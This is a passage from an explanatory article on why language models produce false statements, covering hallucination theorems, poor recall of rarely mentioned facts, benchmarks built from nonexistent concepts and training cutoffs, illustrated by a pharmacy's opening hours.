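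Kalai and colleagues extend the theorem to models that answer questions, and to training text in which some of the answers are "I don't know". They replace $\hat M$ with the fraction of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training text. If that fraction is 20 per cent in a set of 100 million birthday examples, their formula gives, with 99 per cent confidence, an error rate of at least 18 per cent for a calibrated model.

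### Why some models escape

A model that always outputs "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does one that only repeats its training statements. Both are consistent with the theorem because they are badly calibrated. The table applies the bound to the birthday example, ignoring the small fraction $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ and assuming that "I don't know" almost never occurs in the training text.

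| Model | $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ | $\delta$ | Lowest possible error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads 20% of its output over unseen birthdays | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | about 0.2 |
| Only repeats training statements | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "I don't know" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Pretraining tends not to produce either of the two error-free models. Suppose the statements above the threshold make up 70 per cent of a model's output but 80 per cent of the source. Raising the probabilities of those statements by a common factor, and lowering the others to compensate, would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ is exactly the rate at which the loss changes under this adjustment. A training process that can make such a simple adjustment will therefore tend to leave $\delta$ small.

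Nothing similar holds for post-training, which aims at replies that people or programs score highly. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and clearly less so after reinforcement learning. These measurements concern a different kind of calibration from the one in their theorem, but they show that the theorem's main condition can fail for the assistants people use. Post-training can lower the error rate by making the model less calibrated. Whether it does depends on what the scoring rewards, and many common tests reward guessing.

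A model can also fail Is-It-Valid because it is a poor fit for the task. Before neural networks took over, many language models predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model can use only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". Kalai and colleagues prove that it must get at least half of these wrong, however much text it trains on. A better model removes this error completely, but it still couldn't supply a birthday that its training text doesn't contain. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of this work, also distinguishes one-off details, which lead to unavoidable errors in pretraining, from recurring regularities such as grammar, which don't.

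### Innovation

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use Kalai and Vempala's framework to answer how much miscalibration a model would need to avoid producing false statements. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training text, and they call the total probability of those statements the innovation rate.

Every training statement is true in this framework, so a model can hallucinate only if it innovates, meaning that it produces statements missing from its training text. Let $|U|$ be the number of such statements and $K$ the largest possible number of true statements. With probability at least $1-K/|U|$, a model that innovates has some chance of producing a falsehood. With 1,000 truths and a million unseen statements, that probability is at least 99.9 per cent. Das and Srivastava also show that, with the same numbers and 95 per cent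 confidence, at least 98 per cent of what the model generates outside its training text is false. Neither result depends on calibration, so even a badly calibrated model can avoid them only by producing nothing new.

One of their proofs considers two ways a model can assign probability to statements that don't appear in its training text. If the model spreads the probability thinly over many of these statements, the few true ones can receive only a little of it. If it puts a lot of probability on one of them, that statement is almost certainly false, because nothing in the training text distinguishes the true ones from the rest.

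One version of Kalai and Vempala's theorem weakens as the training text grows, and they needed a further assumption to rule out the possibility that enough text would drive errors to zero. Das and Srivastava's bounds don't contain the size of the training text, so more data alone can't eliminate false statements once a model innovates. More data can still reduce errors by leaving less unseen. If the missing mass of birthdays fell from 20 to 5 per cent, a calibrated model's errors would also fall to about 5 per cent. However, the proportion of falsehoods among the new statements it does produce stays high.

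In a small experiment, they trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and measured how often the output was absent from the training set. They labelled about 900 outputs themselves and had four language models judge them too. The two rates rose and fell together. But the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, not whether anything in it was true, so the experiment gives little support for applying the theory to factual claims.

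### What counts as a fact in the theory

Das and Srivastava acknowledge that the framework has no semantic notion of truth. It defines a statement as a fact if the source of the training text contains it, and as a hallucination otherwise. For a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true.

This definition can misclassify statements about the pharmacy. If the source includes the old directory page and nothing newer, "open until 6" counts as a fact because somebody wrote it, and "closes at 5 on Wednesdays" counts as a hallucination, although it is true. The theoretical error rate measures how completely the training text covers its source, so it leaves out errors that arise because the world changed after people wrote about it. This omission matters for opening hours but hardly matters for birthdays, since birthdays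 don't change and most published ones are right.

### When unseen facts can be guessed

The framework also treats unseen facts as unguessable. Kalai and Vempala recognise that this is too strict for some facts. If a person eats the same lunch every day, for example, a model could learn the pattern and make fewer errors. Their analysis allows mild departures from the assumption, but the bound is then weaker.

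Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, show that under the original assumptions, a model has almost no chance of producing a true statement that its training text lacked. Yet language models do produce such statements. Uzunoglu and colleagues note that during their work, frontier models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra.

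Their remedy is to divide unseen statements into a small "frontier" of plausible candidates and a vast remainder of arbitrary ones. The training text makes a frontier statement more likely than a random one without settling whether it is true. Let $\gamma$ be the average probability that a frontier statement the model generates is true. Then

$$\frac{\text{expected new truths}}{\text{expected new falsehoods}}=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

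A model produces one discovery for each falsehood when $\gamma=0.5$, and four when $\gamma=0.8$. Likewise, if the pharmacy is new and 80 per cent of comparable shops close at 6, then "until 6" is right four times in five without any evidence about this shop, which is far better than the original theorem allows.

In this account, the proportion of one-off facts limits discoveries as well as errors, because both come from the probability a model assigns to things it hasn't seen. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training two families of models on data with controlled proportions of one-off facts. The models had to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, or changes to DNA that would alter gene activity in a given way. The correct answers dated from after the models were trained. Models trained on a higher proportion of one-off facts consistently made more correct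 proposals, though the effect weakened when repeated training on the same data made the models less well calibrated. Removing one-off facts from the training text to prevent errors might therefore also reduce the number of correct new answers.

### Errors about facts the text did contain

All the results so far attribute false statements to gaps in the training text. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) show that a model with too little memory makes confident errors even when its training data is perfect and contains every true fact. The model in their setting only has to accept those facts and reject everything else.

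They study facts as random as telephone numbers, hidden among a far larger number of false alternatives. Suppose that a model can devote $b$ bits of memory to each fact, and that training minimises the usual logarithmic loss. One might expect a model short of memory to forget some facts, or to become less confident about all of them. Guo and Li prove that the best strategy is different. It gives every true fact the same high confidence, gives most false statements none, and gives a fraction

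$$q=2^{-b}$$

of the false statements exactly the same high confidence as the facts. With 10 bits per fact, about one false statement in a thousand is indistinguishable from a true one.

This result limits how much abstention can help. If a developer has the system answer only above a certain confidence, any cut-off that removes these errors also removes the facts. Guo and Li show that, with a fixed memory, any rule that accepts or rejects statements based on a score can accept fewer false statements only by rejecting more true ones.

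Researchers trained small networks to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters, and the networks gave some false strings high confidence, as the theory predicts. They also fine-tuned a pretrained language model, Qwen3.5-2B, on 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or real book numbers. For the error rates it reached, the model used 14 to 22 per cent more information than the theoretical minimum, which is fairly close to optimal. These tasks are artificial, and nobody knows how many bits a commercial model devotes to facts such as shop opening hours, so the results don't give an error rate for any chatbot. But they offer an explanation for invented references that missing mass can't provide, and a reason why looking facts up in an external store should help, because the model then has less to memorise.

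### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The strongest claim that false statements are inevitable comes from the theory of computation. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) restates in a stronger form a theorem that Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli published in 2024. There is a way to assign correct answers to all possible inputs such that every language model, whatever its design or training, gets infinitely many wrong. The proof goes through all possible programs and constructs an answer key that disagrees with each of them on infinitely many inputs.

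Suzuki and colleagues argue that this has no practical importance, because infinitely many inputs can still be very rare. There are infinitely many questions longer than a million words, for example, but almost nobody asks one. They prove that a suitable training method and enough good data can make the probability of an error as small as one likes, even though the set of errors remains infinite. They therefore attribute a chatbot's frequent mistakes to its data or algorithms rather than to a law of computation. Their argument is convincing against the theorem, but "enough good data" is a demanding condition. They also set aside the possibility that correct answers change over time, which is what makes questions about opening hours difficult.

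*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects to the same theorem on other grounds. It argues that not every wrong output should be called a hallucination, and that a model could avoid many of the supposedly inevitable errors by answering "I don't know". The paper still considers hallucination inevitable, but because models have to deal with an open world that their training doesn't fully represent.

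A program that abstains on every question is never wrong, but it also gives no answers. In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) examines how many yes-or-no questions a program can answer without making an error. In a formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, no program that always gives a response can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one. A program that never errs must therefore abstain on some questions that have answers. Imamura stresses that this is a worst-case result and does not show how often real systems go wrong.

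Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to treat their theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues go further and describe a system that never hallucinates. It answers questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. Theorems about pretrained models don't apply to it, because it isn't built to match the probabilities of ordinary text. Its answers are only as accurate as its database. It would output "I don't know" about the pharmacy on Mill Street unless somebody had entered the shop's hours, and its answer for Wednesdays would be wrong if nobody had updated them.

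## Why rare facts are learned worst

The missing-mass bound concerns facts that appear in the training text once or never. Experiments show a more gradual relation. The more documents mention a fact, the more likely a model is to get it right. A model may have trained on many thousands of pages that name the capital of France but only one that gives the hours of the Mill Street pharmacy.

### How unevenly text covers facts

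A few names and facts account for much of what people write, and most others appear rarely. The distribution roughly follows a power law. In a simple made-up case, a collection of text states 10,000 different facts, and the number of times it states the fact of rank $r$ is

$$n(r)=\frac{10{,}000}{r}$$

The commonest fact appears 10,000 times, the hundredth appears 100 times and the last appears once.

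| Rank of fact | Mentions of each | Share of all facts | Share of all mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 100 to 10,000 | 1% | 53% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 10 to 99 | 9% | 23.5% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 1 to 10 | 90% | 23.5% |

The bottom row is the long tail. It contains nine-tenths of the facts but less than a quarter of the mentions.

Real text is similarly uneven. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted how often country names appear in the pretraining text of OLMo-2, a family of open models. China appeared 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. Even Luxembourg is far better covered than almost any shop, street or private person.

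### How repetition stores a fact

Each example in pretraining changes the weights slightly. Let $p_f$ be the share of training examples that state fact $f$, and $g_f$ the average change to the weights from one of them. The average change over all examples is then

$$\Delta=\sum_f p_f\,g_f$$

In the made-up collection, the most common fact produces 10,000 changes to the model's weights for every one that the rarest produces. Between a rare fact's few appearances, training on other text keeps changing the same weights and can undo what the model learned. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) calls this "gradient dilution".

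Until a model has stored a fact, it does best by predicting whatever is usual in similar cases. Badhe and colleagues give the example of a model predicting that someone born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant. This prediction lowers the loss whenever it is right, and a few sentences about one exception do little to change it.

A language model's storage is also limited. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites estimates that a model can hold about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per weight. A founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits, or the capacity of two to five weights. A large model can easily store any one such fact but not all of them, and storing the ones that recur in the training data lowers the training loss most.

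A network also represents more things than its vectors have dimensions, so the representations overlap. Badhe and colleagues describe theoretical work in which rare items overlap the most, which makes them easy for common ones to disturb. Tokenizers also tend to split rare names into several tokens, while keeping common English words whole. The model then has to learn both that the pieces belong together and what is true of the thing they name.

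### Measuring accuracy against frequency

Two studies of models that are now long out of date made the relation between frequency and accuracy well known. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and more than 55 per cent when there were about 10,000.

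These counts are rough, since a page can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. When the researchers checked 300 documents by hand, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 per cent contained something relevant. Questions about rare things don't seem to be harder in themselves, because people who had the relevant text in front of them did best on those questions.

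To test whether the documents caused the accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on a large collection of web text. They picked 100 questions from each frequency range and deleted every document relevant to them, about 30 per cent of the collection. They then retrained the model from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those with few, because the original model had rarely answered them correctly.

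They also estimated how large a model would need to be to answer the rare questions well. For a model with $N$ weights, accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents closely followed

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log N$$

so each tenfold increase in size added the same number of percentage points. Extending the line to human accuracy gave more than $10^{18}$ weights, although the paper's introduction mentions $10^{15}$. The larger figure is about 600,000 times the size of the largest open model in Li's 2026 comparison. It is not a reliable forecast, because the largest model behind the line was millions of times smaller than the one it predicts. But the shape of the curve has held up, as Li's later results show.

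*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) measured a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page, which requires no access to the training text. Its test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions covering 16 kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. The best of the ten models tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 35 per cent correctly. Larger models did better mostly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, models with 6 billion and 20 billion weights scored 15 and 16 per cent, and GPT-3 scored 19 per cent.

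Popularity mattered much less for some kinds of question. Models were fairly good at naming the countries of obscure people and places, probably because the country can often be guessed from the name. Low frequency hurts recall most for arbitrary facts, such as who wrote a book.

Models now answer common questions far better than they used to, so several 2026 studies concentrate on rare facts. One of them, *Blind Men and the Elephant*, describes frontier models as increasingly giving the same standard answers to common factual questions, which makes such questions less useful for telling models apart.

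### Facts a model has stored but cannot produce

A model may answer a question wrongly even when the fact is stored in its weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave each model the original article text up to the point where the answer appears and checked whether it could supply the answer. To test recall, they asked ordinary questions without the article.

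By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them when they did not reason first. The table shows Gemini-3-Pro's results on facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the pages.

| | Most viewed pages | Least viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |

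This model's main difficulty with rare Wikipedia facts was therefore recall. Reasoning before answering raised recall by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Recall depends on whether a question follows the order of the text that the model learned from. If an article says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, a model can more easily answer where Oasis played their first gig than which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. GPT-5 recalled 83 per cent of stored facts when the question followed the article's order and 74 per cent when it reversed that order. Reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, where the model only had to recognise the answer. Rephrasing a question without reversing it made no significant difference.

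Changing the name in a question has a larger effect. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 14,672 facts, using each subject's standard Wikipedia title and then its other names. Pythia-12B, an open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Occasionally only the less standard name produced the right answer. Pythia-12B gave José García Castro's sport as baseball, but correctly answered "soccer" when the question called him Pepillo II. Aliases and abbreviations did much more harm than missing accents and punctuation, which had little effect.

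A model might store facts about a subject separately under each of its names or link them all to the one subject. To find out, Nishida and colleagues counted how often the training text mentioned a subject under any name, and how often under the name used in the question. They then measured how closely each count correlated with accuracy after removing the effect of the other. For Pythia-12B, this partial correlation was 0.14 for all names together and 0.07 for the name in the question. When the question used the standard title, it was 0.15 for all names and about zero for that title alone.

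These correlations are weak, but they suggest that reading about someone under one name helps a model answer questions that use another, and that the model connects the two names only partly. For example, residents may still call the Mill Street pharmacy by its previous owner's name, while the only page with its hours uses the company's name. A model could have stored those hours and still fail to produce them when a resident asks about the pharmacy by the old name.

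### Interference from better-known names

Chan and colleagues studied how name frequency affects a model's answers over the course of training, using questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. OLMo-2's pretraining text mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times, although Brazil has about 15 times the area. Small models trained from scratch first chose the country whose name appeared more often in the training text, then chose according to the order of the two names in the question, and finally chose the larger country.

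The researchers also trained models on text selected so that all countries appeared about equally often. These models had a much weaker preference for frequent names and learned to compare areas sooner, so the uneven frequency of countries in ordinary text was at least partly responsible for both problems. The evidence is imperfect because choosing different passages also changes the subjects the text covers. Even late in training on ordinary text, the small models were more accurate when the correct country was also the more frequent one.

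The same order of phases appeared in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion weights. At the earliest saved stage of the largest model, name frequency was the best predictor of its answers on 15 of 18 tasks. These included eight of the nine tasks that asked for the smaller of two things, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. The versions with 1 billion and 7 billion weights never learned to compare countries' areas. Chan and colleagues tested only comparisons, but their results suggest that when a fact is too rare in the training text for a model to learn it, the model may never lose its earlier preference for familiar names.

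Finished models also confuse rare names with popular ones. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes models as prone to mixing up rare facts with better-known ones. Li cites a 2025 finding, the "law of knowledge overshadowing", that popular facts suppress less popular ones and that errors increase with the logarithm of popularity. If a much larger town also has a pharmacy on Mill Street, a model could give that pharmacy's hours instead.

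### Questions about things that do not exist

Testing a model on rare facts is laborious because somebody has to find the right answers. Jung and Gonen (2026) avoided this in *PHANTOMBENCH* by asking about 62,411 things that don't exist, for which any description is false. They made the names by recombining parts of real ones, producing terms such as "entermolecule chemistry" and events such as the "Battle for Wagner". They discarded any name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and every other reply counted as a hallucination.

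Six widely used open models hallucinated in 16 per cent of replies when asked whether a made-up term existed, and in 33 per cent when asked what it meant. The gap was wider for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, at 6 and 42 per cent on a sample of about a thousand terms. A model can therefore often recognise a made-up term when asked directly, but describe it anyway when the question assumes it exists. When asked where the fictitious "Delta Air train crash" happened, Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York.

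Across all the questions, Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated in 7 per cent of replies and Gemma 3 12B in 73 per cent. Larger models did not consistently hallucinate less. When asked what made-up terms meant, a Llama model with 70 billion weights hallucinated about twice as often as the one with 8 billion. In the Qwen 3 family, the rate mostly fell as size increased to 14 billion weights, then rose at 32 billion.

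Jung and Gonen propose these made-up concepts as a stand-in for rare real ones. They tested this across 64 combinations of model, concept type and question type. How often models abstained on nonexistent concepts correlated strongly (0.78) with how often they abstained on real concepts that appeared at most 15 times in the collection. The correlation was much weaker (0.31) for concepts that appeared at least 500 times.

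The benchmark is therefore a reasonable guide to how often a model will attempt an answer about something obscure. It is a poorer guide to how often the answer will be wrong, since a reply about a real but rare disease or festival may be true. A model can also score low for hallucination because it is too cautious. Llama 3.1 8B and two similarly cautious models abstained relatively often on common concepts too.

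A model sometimes replaces an unfamiliar name with a similar one without saying so, which further complicates the scoring. Given the invented term "deathinducing excitation", for instance, a model might explain the real "death-inducing signaling complex". Every sentence in the reply could be accurate, and the user might never notice that it is about something else.

### Whether larger models solve the problem

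Li measured how models' knowledge grows with their size, using 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights. As in the 2022 results, accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of weights. The made-up collection of 10,000 facts shows why a power law can produce this relation, assuming that a model learns the most common facts first and that people ask about each fact in proportion to how often it appears in the text.

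| Facts learned | Questions answered, if people ask in proportion to mentions | Questions answered, if people ask about every fact equally often |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 76% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 84% | 20% |
| 4,000 | 91% | 40% |

In the middle column, each doubling of stored facts adds about 7 percentage points. A model can therefore average an excellent score on popular questions without having learned most facts, and someone who asks mainly about rare things will get much worse results than that average.

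Better training methods have not removed the need for size. Li compared 100 open models by release date and found no significant improvement over time in factual accuracy at a given size, although small models have become much better at reasoning. Li argues that a general method of reasoning can be stored in little space, whereas an arbitrary fact such as a founding year takes up the same space however good the model is.

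Models learn rarer facts as they grow. Li and other researchers have regularly asked new models about Hackergame, an annual computer-security contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o could identify the contest but invented the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenges from 2023, and by April 2026 several models could list challenges from consecutive years. But Li found that when asked about a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations, even a model with 1.6 trillion weights could not reliably name the person's field and one real piece of their work.

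A much larger test had less favourable results. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, asked five open models about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and in English. They repeated each question eight times per model and classed a fact as unknown if fewer than a quarter of the valid answers were correct. Depending on the model and language, 67 to 93 per cent of the facts were unknown. Even in the most popular tenth, the figure was at least 58 per cent for every model. Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights had nearly twice as many known facts as the version with 12 billion, but at least 80 per cent were still unknown in each language.

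These figures seem to conflict with Calderon and colleagues' finding that frontier models have stored nearly everything, but the two studies tested different things. Calderon and colleagues used larger commercial models and more prominent facts, and gave the models the original article text as a cue. Aijaz and colleagues used open models with at most 120 billion weights and gave no such cue. They argue that the unknown facts are missing from the models, because for 91 to 98 per cent of them, none of the eight attempts produced the right answer. This doesn't rule out that some are stored and hard to retrieve, but a user who asks an ordinary question gets a wrong answer either way.

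The findings on what reasoning can do are more consistent. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, reasoning let models built for it recover 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and no more than 20 per cent of those they had not stored. In Aijaz and colleagues' tests, reasoning raised the share of Arabic questions that Gemma 4 12B answered reliably from 6.5 to only 9 per cent. Two of the models in those tests also used about twice as many reasoning tokens on facts they didn't know as on facts they did, and nearly all of the reasoning on unknown facts ended in a wrong answer.

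Making a model larger helps it learn facts that enough people have written about. It helps much less with one pharmacy's hours, which may appear on only one page, and not at all with a family's arrangements for collecting a prescription, which nobody has published.

### Whose questions fall in the tail

Badhe and colleagues divide the long tail into four overlapping kinds of rarity: language, culture and place, specialist field, and time. People whose language, region or work receives little coverage online will ask about rare facts in their everyday questions, while a user in a large English-speaking city may do so only occasionally.

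Aijaz and colleagues tested the same facts about Arab culture in Arabic and English, so their results can separate the effect of language from that of place. For gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, 75 per cent of the facts were unknown in Arabic and 67 per cent in English. Switching to English helped a little, but the larger problem was how little the model had learned about the region.

Language had a stronger effect on how often a model answered "I don't know". When Llama 3.1 8B lacked a fact, it gave an answer like this to 51.5 per cent of questions in Arabic and 5 per cent in English. Someone asking about the same subject in English was therefore much more likely to receive a false answer. All five models abstained more often in Arabic, though the size of the difference varied.

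Consulting a second chatbot offers little protection, because models tend to lack the same facts. When one model lacked a fact, a model from another family also lacked it in 76 to 99 per cent of cases. Much of this overlap is unavoidable when both models lack most of the facts, but the rate was still 4 to 22 percentage points higher than the share of all the facts that the second model lacked.

Models show similar gaps in other languages and regions. Badhe and colleagues cite research in which models performed much worse in African languages such as Amharic and Sepedi. These languages have little training text, and their complex word forms break into many tokens. Models also do worse on messages in Indian languages typed in the Latin alphabet, a common way of writing them online, even when they seem to interpret the message correctly. In another test, models ranked the popularity of holidays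 accurately for the United States but much less accurately for sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia.

Even people who speak a well-covered language may ask about subjects that the training data covers poorly. Badhe and colleagues report that models can do well on bar examinations and still invent answers about local statutes or lower-court procedures, which tenants and small businesses often need to know. Models also do worse on rare diseases than on common ones. Historical questions are harder when a community's records were digitised late or only in part.

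Zhang and colleagues suggest that these gaps could reinforce themselves. Users who get wrong answers about obscure subjects may lose confidence and stop asking, which would leave developers with fewer examples for training later models. They consider this mechanism likely but have not measured it. If they are right, records of what people ask chatbots will understate how much people want to know about poorly covered places and subjects.

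## Events that no training text contains

A model can sometimes recall even a very rare fact if somebody wrote it down before training ended, but many everyday questions depend on facts that no training text contains. Suppose a pharmacy changed its hours last month, after the model was trained. A customer asks an assistant when the pharmacy closes, whether they have already taken today's tablet, and whether the assistant has asked the pharmacy for more. The answers depend on the new hours, what the customer did this morning, and what the assistant's software did a minute ago. Parametric knowledge, which is what a model can state from its weights alone, can't include any of these facts.

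| Statement | What would make it true | What could carry the information | What a model may produce without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The pharmacy closes at 5 today" | The shop's present hours | A page written since the change | The old hours, a typical hour, or a refusal |
| "You have taken today's tablet" | What the customer did this morning | The customer's message, or a dispenser that records each dose | A guess from what people usually do, or a question |
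| "I have sent your request" | Whether the request reached the pharmacy | A confirmation from the pharmacy's system | The sentence that usually follows such a request |

### The training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training text contains no events. Every model is out of date on the day of its release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a cutoff of January 2026 for a model released on 9 June. Anthropic lists a cutoff of June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2 and its other current models, so in early December they lacked about five months of events.

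A model's knowledge thins out gradually towards its training cutoff date, because people go on writing about an event for years. An election produces some text on the night, more over the following months, and more again when the next election comes round. A model trained soon after the election gets only the earliest of this text, so a single cutoff date misleadingly suggests that its knowledge is complete up to that point.

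For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed between versions of a medical guideline. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71 per cent of the time and the outdated one 15 per cent. Across the models tested, accuracy declined steadily for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that this is because other texts have had more time to cite the older guidelines, but they did not test this explanation.

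The date that matters to a user is therefore the effective cutoff, a term from Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages and measured a model's perplexity on each version. If $D_{r,t}$ is the version of source $r$ from month $t$, the effective cutoff for that source is

$$t^*_r=\arg\min_t\ \text{perplexity}(D_{r,t})$$

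which is the month whose text the model predicts best. The developers of RedPajama, a family of open models, had included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the effective cutoff was around the middle of 2019. More than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia pages in the training text were versions from before 2023. Automated collections of web pages pick up old copies from other sites, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ slightly.

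The effective cutoff also varies by topic. Meta gives December 2023 as the cutoff for its model Llama 3.3 70B. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events and looked for sudden falls in accuracy by date. Llama's accuracy fell for events from February 2023 and again for events from that September. But when Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on American economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, its accuracy was no better than chance for dates after mid-2021. The two tests use different scoring, so the gap is only approximate. A gap is plausible because far more pages report a famous person's death than mention one month's exchange rate.

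Asking a model for its cutoff doesn't settle the matter, as Pęzik and colleagues' results for four models of 2024 and 2025 show.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Falls in accuracy on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
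| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |

Models also behaved very differently once their knowledge ran out. After each model's last fall in accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95 per cent of the questions, gpt-oss-120b declined 32 per cent, and Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, declined 13 per cent. The last two therefore answered most of the questions, usually wrongly.

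### A model has no clock

A language model has today's date only if the software running it puts the date in the input or a tool supplies it.

In van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, the researchers measured what models treat as the present in two ways. They asked some models directly for the year. They also gave models openings such as "In 2021 there" and compared the probability of a past-tense verb ("was") with that of a present or future one ("is", "will"). The year implied by a model's grammar is the earliest one for which the past tense is less likely:

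$$\min\{\,y : p_y(\text{past}) < p_y(\text{present or future})\,\}$$

In 13 pretrained models, the time treated as "this year" differed from the training cutoff by ten months on average, so the present in their grammar is roughly when the training text ends.

Putting a date in the input only partly solves this problem. The researchers trained a small OLMo 2 model to use a year given in its instructions, then tested it with 351 different years. The model named the given year correctly 94.6 per cent of the time, but its verb tenses shifted to match only 1.7 per cent of the time. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, always named the right year, and its tenses matched for 53 per cent of the years. The test was harder than ordinary use because most of the years were decades or centuries away from the real one, and verb tense is a narrow measure. Even so, a model can state today's date correctly and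 still continue a sentence as if last year had not happened yet. The date also gives the model no information about events since its training data ended.

### How old and new versions of a fact compete

A model can give an outdated answer even when its training text includes the update. Suppose nine pages give the pharmacy's old Wednesday closing time, 6, and one newer page gives the correct time, 5. If nothing in the wording distinguishes the pages, training loss is lowest when the model gives "6" a probability of 0.9 and "5" a probability of 0.1. An assistant that always picks the most likely token will then answer "6" every time. *Set the Clock* (2024) describes models in this position as having a "chaotic sense of time".

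Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, studied such errors with 3,511 questions about who held a role, such as head coach or head of government, in a given year. Their examples from Llama 2 show three different mistakes:

- Asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, the model named Thomas Tuchel, who had left before its cutoff.
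- Asked who was governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, it named Tom Wolf, who was still in office at the cutoff.
- Asked who coaches the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, it named someone who does not appear in the recorded list of coaches at all.

Newer training text would help with Pennsylvania but might not help with Paris, where the model failed to learn of a change from before its cutoff.

Elbadry and colleagues also conclude that several candidate names compete as a model retrieves an answer. They took the average difference between a model's internal vectors for outdated answers and for correct ones, and added it to the vectors while the model was answering. In all five models tested this way, the outdated name became less likely, while the score of the current name rose or barely changed.

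A model can be confident in an outdated answer. When models named someone who had left before the cutoff, they were more confident in 31 per cent of those answers than in the typical correct answer. Confidence-based methods were also close to useless for detecting facts that had changed since the cutoff. Given one changed fact and one unchanged fact, they ranked the changed one as more suspect 49 to 56 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent is chance.

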